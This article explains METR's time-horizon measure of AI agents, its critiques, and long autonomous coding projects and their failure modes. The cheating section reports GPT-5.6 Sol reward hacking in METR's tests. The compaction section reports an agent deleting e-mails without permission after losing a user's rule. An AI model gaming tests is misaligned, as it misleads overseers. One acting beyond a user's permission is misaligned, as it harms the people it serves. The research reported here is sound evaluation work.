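Readers can learn little about a model from its success rate unless they know how hard the tasks were. METR measures difficulty by how long the tasks take humans.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures task length because agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together, so longer tasks should be harder for them. METR also found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model could do it.

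### How METR works out a time horizon

The procedure has five steps, as METR describes it:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear result that a program can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human task time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is two hours.
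3. It chooses a harness for the model on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time.
4. AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated. People review these and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human task time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

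The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

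METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes 3.36 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 3.36, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.41), or about 0.66. The odds are even at 12 hours, so on a 24-hour task they are 0.66 to 1, a chance of about 40%.

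So this model would still finish two in five tasks twice as long as its horizon, and it would fail one in five tasks that take a person only 70 minutes.

### Why success falls so slowly

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. It is the compounding-error formula from the puzzle experiments, with minutes instead of moves:

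P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

The 80% horizon is then always 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)). For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours 52 minutes instead of 70 minutes.

| Human task time | Logistic curve, slope 0.41 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
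| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar pattern to Opus 4.6. On METR's first set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values also give a slope of about 0.41. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

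One possible reason for the flatter curve is that agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, as METR found with GPT-5. It estimated the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

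A mixture like this can produce a flat curve even if Ord is right about each task separately. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its overall success rate is 83% at 70 minutes, 47% at 12 hours and 42% at 24 hours, close to the logistic column in the table. Nearly all its successes on the longest tasks come from the 100-hour group.

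The chance that a model will finish a particular 24-hour job could therefore be far from 40%, even near zero or near certainty, depending on the kind of work. For someone who wants to delegate such a job, a few trial runs on similar jobs would be a better guide than the horizon.

The slope matters even more to people who need high reliability. If the logistic curve held at high success rates, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 98% success only on tasks of about one minute, compared with 21 minutes under a constant failure rate. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more very short tasks. It is hard to time people on such tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

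### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has revised its estimates several times. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

The figures below for models up to GPT-5 are those METR published in January. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from METR's data file as of October 2026, via Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. It includes the correction, which lowered the model's horizon from 5.3 hours to 4.9. The Opus 4.6 figure is METR's estimate, as Lee reported it in April.

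| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
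| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals widen as models improve because the models fail fewer of the tasks. METR needs some tasks well above the 50% point to locate it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Lee reports that METR's own staff have urged people not to rely too much on the latest figures, and David Rein has stressed how noisy they are.

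Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the one for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and that the jump may be partly a statistical artefact. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5. But both Opus models took the same tests, so some of the error affects both. Lee doesn't doubt that Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.5, but how much better is uncertain.

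METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called for longer tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizon is easier to measure for such a model because METR has more tasks of that length. Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview.

### How fast the horizon is growing

Growth rates are a bit more dependable than the horizons themselves, but they also depend on the tasks and the starting year.

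| Period | Doubling time, first task set | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period barely moved, partly because METR reused its old measurements of models from before 2023. The trend since 2023 became about 20% faster because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The original GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

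METR also moved its tests to different software in January. To check whether this alone changed the results, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals. But GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often in the old system.

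An exponential curve fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR hasn't fitted a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. Without such a sign, small differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of where the growth will stop.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version, TH2. Newsroom America reports that it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. It also adds more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR originally reported.

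Longer tasks should raise the ceiling that made the spring results so uncertain, but they are hard to produce. Earlier in the year, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could build new software tasks long enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026. The post argued that by then agents would probably fail less than half the time even on 24-hour tasks. METR also has to find out how long the new tasks take people, which is expensive when a task takes several weeks.

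### When a model cheats on the test

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests (researchers call this reward hacking), which left its time horizon very uncertain. METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if the runs with cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the scoring rule alone accounts for a difference equal to more than 16 months of progress.

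The gap is so large partly because the curve is flat. With a slope of 0.41, raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 87% moves the horizon from 11 to 270 hours. If the model cheated mainly on the longest tasks, counting the runs where it cheated as successes would also flatten the curve, and an even smaller rise at 11 hours would move the horizon that far. METR also had few tasks longer than 16 hours, so its 270-hour estimate came almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

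It isn't obvious which rule is right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a good reason to count the run as a failure. But the model may have been able to do the task without cheating and cheated only because that was easier. Leaving these runs out could make the model look better than it is, since it may cheat more often on tasks it finds hard.

The lower number is more useful to a customer, because a program that passes its tests only by containing the expected answers won't work on new data. However, 11 hours may not be the limit of what the model could do if it attempted every task properly.

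### How reliable are the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR bases its results on an extremely small and biased sample of its peers. METR's page says the professionals it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are skilled but not necessarily typical.

METR has timed people on few of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring current models. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take at least eight hours, it had timed people on only five, compared with six of 14 in the first set. For the rest, it relied on estimates, such as an expert's guess.

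*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), points out that METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, even if it comes from a couple of attempts or an estimate. Allowing for the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times, as large as the usual spread between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

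METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes the models look worse than they are. If three people try a task, and one finishes in four hours while the other two give up after eight, METR records four hours, although most people would evidently need longer. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times were twice as long, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler needed more data to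 test this and asked METR for it. AI wrote practically all the code for the analysis, so an independent check of the exact percentages would be useful.

At the November growth rate, a 2.3-fold error equals a little over four months of progress. That is serious for judging what a model can do today but matters much less for a forecast several years ahead.

### People who don't know the project

The people METR hires see each task for the first time. An employee who has worked on a program for years knows where its parts are and why they were written that way, and can often fix a fault in a fraction of the time. Naam reports estimates that such an employee could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take the employee 72 minutes.

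METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It chose tasks that need no background knowledge so that the comparison would be fair to people and agents.

This makes it risky to convert a horizon into working days. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work, even at 50% reliability. The conversion may still be right for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

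### Training for the test

In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel argues that a developer could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on the kinds of task METR uses. METR makes those kinds public, and Goel counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025.

A few tasks can change the measured horizon substantially. If a model solves seven of 14 tasks near its horizon and extra training lets it solve two more, its success rate on them rises from 50% to 64%. If METR fitted the curve to those tasks alone, with a slope of 0.41, the horizon would become roughly 2.7 times as long. METR actually fits the curve to all the tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

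METR keeps many of its tasks private and runs them only through providers that don't store the data, so developers can't easily train on the exact questions. They can still train on similar ones, and might do so without intending to influence the chart. Programming and cybersecurity are valuable skills in themselves, and they are easy to train models in because a program can check the results.

An improvement from such training is real for anyone who needs that kind of work, but misleading as a measure of general ability. The experiments on transfer found mostly narrow gains, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

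### Tidy tasks and messy work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of his evidence comes from METR's own description of them. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgement they need. No task involves other agents who might cooperate or compete. Few require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalise a single mistake severely.

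Real projects often have all of these features. An engineer who moves a company's customer records to a new system has to ask colleagues what the old fields mean, keep the service running, and avoid permanently deleting anything. If METR turned this into a task with a fixed copy of the data and a script to check the result, most of those difficulties would disappear, but the task might still take a person several hours.

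METR examined the effect in its original paper by rating its longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the surroundings change while the model works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth. But none of the tasks had more than half of the 16 features, so METR couldn't test whether the same holds for the messiest real work.

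Results on the same task can vary with how it is scored. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a colleague, for instance because it lacks documentation or breaks the project's conventions.

The November update partly addresses the objection by adding more open-ended tasks, including tasks that require judgement, where models did worse. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the change but said much more work was needed.

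A model's measured horizon can understate or overstate the length of task it can finish. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler when their measured horizons were far shorter than the weeks or months a person would need for these very well-specified projects. But for ordinary research work inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates 80% horizons of only minutes.

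## What have models built in runs of hours or days?

In 2025, developers began to advertise how long their models could keep working: seven hours for OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, more than 30 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than 24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Running times alone don't show how many similar runs failed, how much people helped, or whether the result was any good. Some projects from 2026 are easier to judge, because there is a program to examine and at least a partial account of how the agents built it.

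### How an agent keeps going

A programming agent such as Claude Code usually works for a while, then stops to ask a question or report progress, and waits. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple way to keep it working. A short script starts Claude with a file of standing instructions and, whenever a session ends, starts a new one with the same file. The script repeats this indefinitely, though Claude once accidentally shut it down along with itself. The instructions tell Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of them, choose what to do next, and continue until the work is perfect.

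Each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so agents have to save anything later sessions will need in a file. Carlini's agents kept progress notes and, when stuck on a bug, often listed the fixes that had already failed. They also shared their code through git, a system that records every saved change (a "commit") and merges work from several people or programs.

Another option is compaction, which summarizes the session so that it can continue past the context window. The agent loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless it also saved that detail elsewhere.

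Large projects usually have several agents working at once. In Carlini's project, no agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the slower agent's claim, and that agent had to pick another. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used a hierarchy. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

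An agent in a loop also needs tests, mainly to check whether its last change helped. Carlini put most of his effort into them. He kept their output to a few lines, since thousands of lines would fill the context window. Claude also can't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent reran its own sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something, while other agents ran different samples. If 16 agents each run their own random 10%, together they cover about 81% of the tests.

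### Three large projects

The table compares three projects, as described by Carlini, by Cursor in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and by Jarred Sumner (2026) in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The cost of the Bun project comes from The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | July 2026, about work done in May |
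| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI models | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 |
| Running time | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines | Over a million lines |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | About $165,000 |

None of these was one model reasoning continuously for days. The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session would have lasted under three hours even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock.

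### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. Carlini asked for a new compiler for the C language, written in Rust, that was compatible with the established compiler GCC and could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He specified some of the design but gave no details of how to build it. The agents had no internet access, but they could still have drawn on memory, because GCC and other C compilers are open source and were probably in the training data.

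Carlini had given earlier models the same task. The previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

At first, each agent took a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. This division of work failed with the Linux kernel because compiling it is one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

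Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and switching some of them to GCC narrowed it down. If each test rules out half the files, ten tests can find one bad file among a thousand. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time. Finding pairs of files that failed only in combination took another technique.

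The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. It also compiles the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL and the video game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Its limits are substantial:

- Programs it compiles run less efficiently than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
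- On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this has to fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's came to more than 60, so its compiler calls GCC for that part.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. Chris Lattner, a well-known compiler engineer, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Carlini calls the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

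The agents in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) had some human help. Carlini didn't steer individual sessions, but he watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When agents began breaking existing features late in the project, he added stricter checks on every change. Someone who couldn't write good compiler tests would probably have ended up with a much worse compiler.

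The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line in the finished compiler. A line of code is perhaps a dozen tokens, so only about 1% of what they wrote ended up in the compiler. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes and discarded attempts.

### Cursor's web browser

A week after Cursor's announcement, Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the company's agents had built a web browser while running for a week without human intervention. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works".

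Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), which reprints a post by the developer Simon Willison, describes how Google's home page looked in the new browser. It was mostly correct, but the buttons had lost their styling, a huge plus sign appeared near one of them, and the name on the tab was garbled.

Willison had recently predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI, and now thought he might have been three years off. He had also said that browsers' existing conformance suites would make this possible. These are large sets of tests that check whether a browser follows the web's published standards.

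The evidence for the browser is weaker than for the compiler, which compiles large programs that people use every day. Displaying a page that looks roughly right is a much less demanding test, and the judge in Cursor's system was another AI agent. Cursor describes hundreds of agents running at once, while an interview with the engineer behind it, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), mentions thousands in its title. The browser has at least ten times as much code as the compiler, so the number of lines doesn't show how well a project turned out.

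Cursor had already turned this research into a product by February 2026, when it opened long-running agents to customers on its larger plans (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026).

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wrote the first version himself in Zig, a language in which programmers have to specify when the program frees memory. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run, so Sumner wanted to move all 535,496 lines to Rust.

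He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old design and behaviour. Bun's tests, which make about a million separate checks, are in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. So before the agents wrote anything, he had an exact description of the goal (the old code) and a way to check the result.

Before Claude translated Bun, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448.

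About two minutes later, the agents were undoing each other's work, because several were running git commands that set aside or erase unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. The agents then fixed the errors the compiler reported, got Bun's main commands running, and worked through the tests.

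Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would free it later, but also freed it immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. This code had compiled without errors, even though preventing such bugs was the reason for choosing Rust.

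Sumner was there for most of the 11 days the agents ran, reading their output and telling Claude to change the process when something went wrong. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, counts 88 of the 6,502 commits as coming from his own computer, including work on the architecture and the final merge. That count probably understates his part, because commits don't record how often he read output or rewrote instructions. The project is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with 64 agents than of what agents can do by themselves.

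Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and starts 10% faster on Linux, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, when the latest full release was 1.3.14. The Decoder reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. But Anthropic owns Bun as well as Claude, and it chose to publish this project. Some of the promised safety is also still to come, because Sumner plans to wait until after the release to reduce the amount of "unsafe" code, where Rust's compiler doesn't enforce all its memory rules.

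Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Nobody has tested this estimate, and it could be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding programs without their source

People publish projects like these when they succeed, so the published examples can't show how often agents fail. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, tests many models on the same large projects under the same conditions.

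In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The model gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any input and see the output. It has no internet access or human help. It can check its code against the visible tests any number of times, and Epoch AI uses compaction to keep runs going.

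Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the model's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of them. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so a model can't succeed by storing the answers to the visible ones. Scoring happens on a separate system without the original program, so the model's code can't secretly run it. Epoch also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded on the current version of the benchmark.

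Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt the smallest programs. When a model failed a task, it typically still passed at least 90% of that task's tests. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The best-known result is a rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks without AI, so at 40 hours a week, the model was about 6 to 49 times as fast. Strictly speaking, it didn't solve the task, because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for dates.

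The same strictness may explain a disagreement about the hardest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large ones. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes a statement from the MirrorCode paper that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both can be true if near-perfect versions count as successes in the paper, as they seem to for gotree. In the overall results Clark quotes, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and did badly on a mathematics package and an e-mail authentication library.

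The benchmark's longest run, on a large program, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. It ended without a complete solution, if The Decoder's account of the large programs is right.

The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch tested whether the models could recall the code. They rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised, so recall doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped.

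A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time. This fits gotree, which has 16,000 lines, or about 400 per command. The model still had to design the structure of the whole program, which people would count as part of the skill. But its success on gotree is better evidence that an agent can complete many moderate-sized tasks than that it can handle one large task with interdependent parts.

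### Later scores

Epoch's current leaderboard for MirrorCode drops the small programs and gives each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the June figures, and the 19-day run would now exceed the time limit.

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is a separate benchmark of rewriting programs in new languages, so it is closer to the Bun project. It shows the following scores for 29 October:

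| Model | Accuracy | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | $75.83 | 3 h 20 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | $57.82 | 2 h 12 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | $44.36 | 59 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | $112.97 | 3 h 19 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | $6.51 | 1 h 36 min |

Astra came within about two points of the top score in less than a third of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was less than five points behind the leader at under a tenth of the cost. Working longer doesn't explain the differences between these models' scores.

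### Why these tasks suited agents

The compiler, Bun and the MirrorCode programs all had an exact definition of success, a working program to compare with, and automatic checks that agents could run constantly. These conditions matter because, under the compounding-error formula from the puzzle experiments, an agent can finish runs about ten times as long if tests catch nine out of ten of its mistakes and it fixes those, even though the model itself is no better.

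Tests help only with the faults they detect. Carlini warns that an agent will solve the wrong problem if the check is flawed, and that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He had assigned separate agents to improve the compiler's own code and the speed of the programs it produced, but both code quality and speed stayed well below what experts achieve. A lack of checks may explain the weaker code, since no program can reliably judge good design. But speed is easy to measure, so the model had apparently reached the limit of its ability there.

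Results also depend on how people set up the work. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 20 long programming tasks, and every system passed fewer than 20% of them, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler. Agents improved when they could use error messages to correct themselves, but they improved more when a person wrote them a plan or worked with them.

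## How do long runs go wrong?

An agent on a long run can make an early mistake and build on it, as models did in the long addition experiments. It can also lose information it had, drift from its goal, write code that it later struggles to extend, or pass a check without doing the task.

### Finding things in a long input

A model may use text poorly even when the text fits in its context window. To use a fact from early in a run, the model has to pick it out from everything else in its input, and a longer input usually contains more passages that resemble that fact. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy "context rot".

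For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, by keeping the questions the same and adding irrelevant text. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Models generally did well when the surrounding text was short, but their accuracy fell as the text grew longer. Accuracy fell faster when the question and the answer were less similar in meaning. Adding even one misleading sentence, such as a professor's advice to write every day, lowered it further.

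Newer models are much better at this kind of search. In the MRCR test, a model has to find a particular request in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. OpenAI reports that with eight similar requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. On texts half as long, they scored 91.5% and 100%.

Finding a passage is only part of the work. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but scores dropped sharply on harder ones.

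### What a summary leaves out

Compaction can happen too late or at a bad moment. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a harness that waits until the context window is nearly full leaves the agent working for many steps with outdated or wrong text. One that compacts at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subtask and erase something the agent still needs.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's performance drops when its history is summarized partway through a task. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had one of 12 models reduce the history to about 10% of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent then solved only 56.7% of the tasks on average. Summaries by Claude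 Opus 5 gave the best result, 68.5%.

The timing of the summary had opposite effects on web research and programming:

| Point at which the run stopped | Research, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, with files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A late summary has to preserve more for a research agent, whose evidence exists only in its context, than for a programming agent, whose progress is mostly in files that survive compaction. Even in programming, the later summaries helped, probably because the files don't record which ideas the agent had already rejected.

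Chen and colleagues found that the summaries caused failures in two main ways. If a summary left out finished work, the agent often repeated that work and ran out of actions. If a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early. An agent can therefore wrongly report a task as complete without trying to cheat.

The 56.7% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. The programming runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far too few to need compaction, and a 10% limit is harsh. The agent also got only as many actions as the successful run had left, so a slightly longer route to the same answer counted as a failure.

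In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used longer and more realistic tasks, such as reproducing research papers, and triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more. The study had only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

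### Instructions that disappear

An agent can finish a task after compaction and still break the user's rules. The summary may leave out a rule like "don't delete anything until I confirm" because the agent doesn't need it to continue the task. If the user only typed the rule into the conversation, the agent can't recover it from files.

One task in Salle and colleagues' study was to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth left out 1.93, although the models were explicitly told to include constraints. A rule that is missing from one summary can't come back in the next. Part of the increase may also come from differences between models, because most of the runs with many compactions at the lowest threshold used GPT models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted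 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The same study examined 44 real programming sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. It deleted none in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted e-mails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction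 survived.

In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in the real sessions. The rate was lower partly because most of the summarising models were small and open, and partly because the researchers inserted the instructions into long, mostly unrelated conversations. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

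The most effective remedy was a separate program that extracted the user's constraints, stored them outside the summary and added them back after each compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. In the e-mail test, repeating the rule in the user's next message helped less, reducing the number of sessions with violations from 30 to 13. Both results suggest putting lasting rules where the summariser can't remove them.

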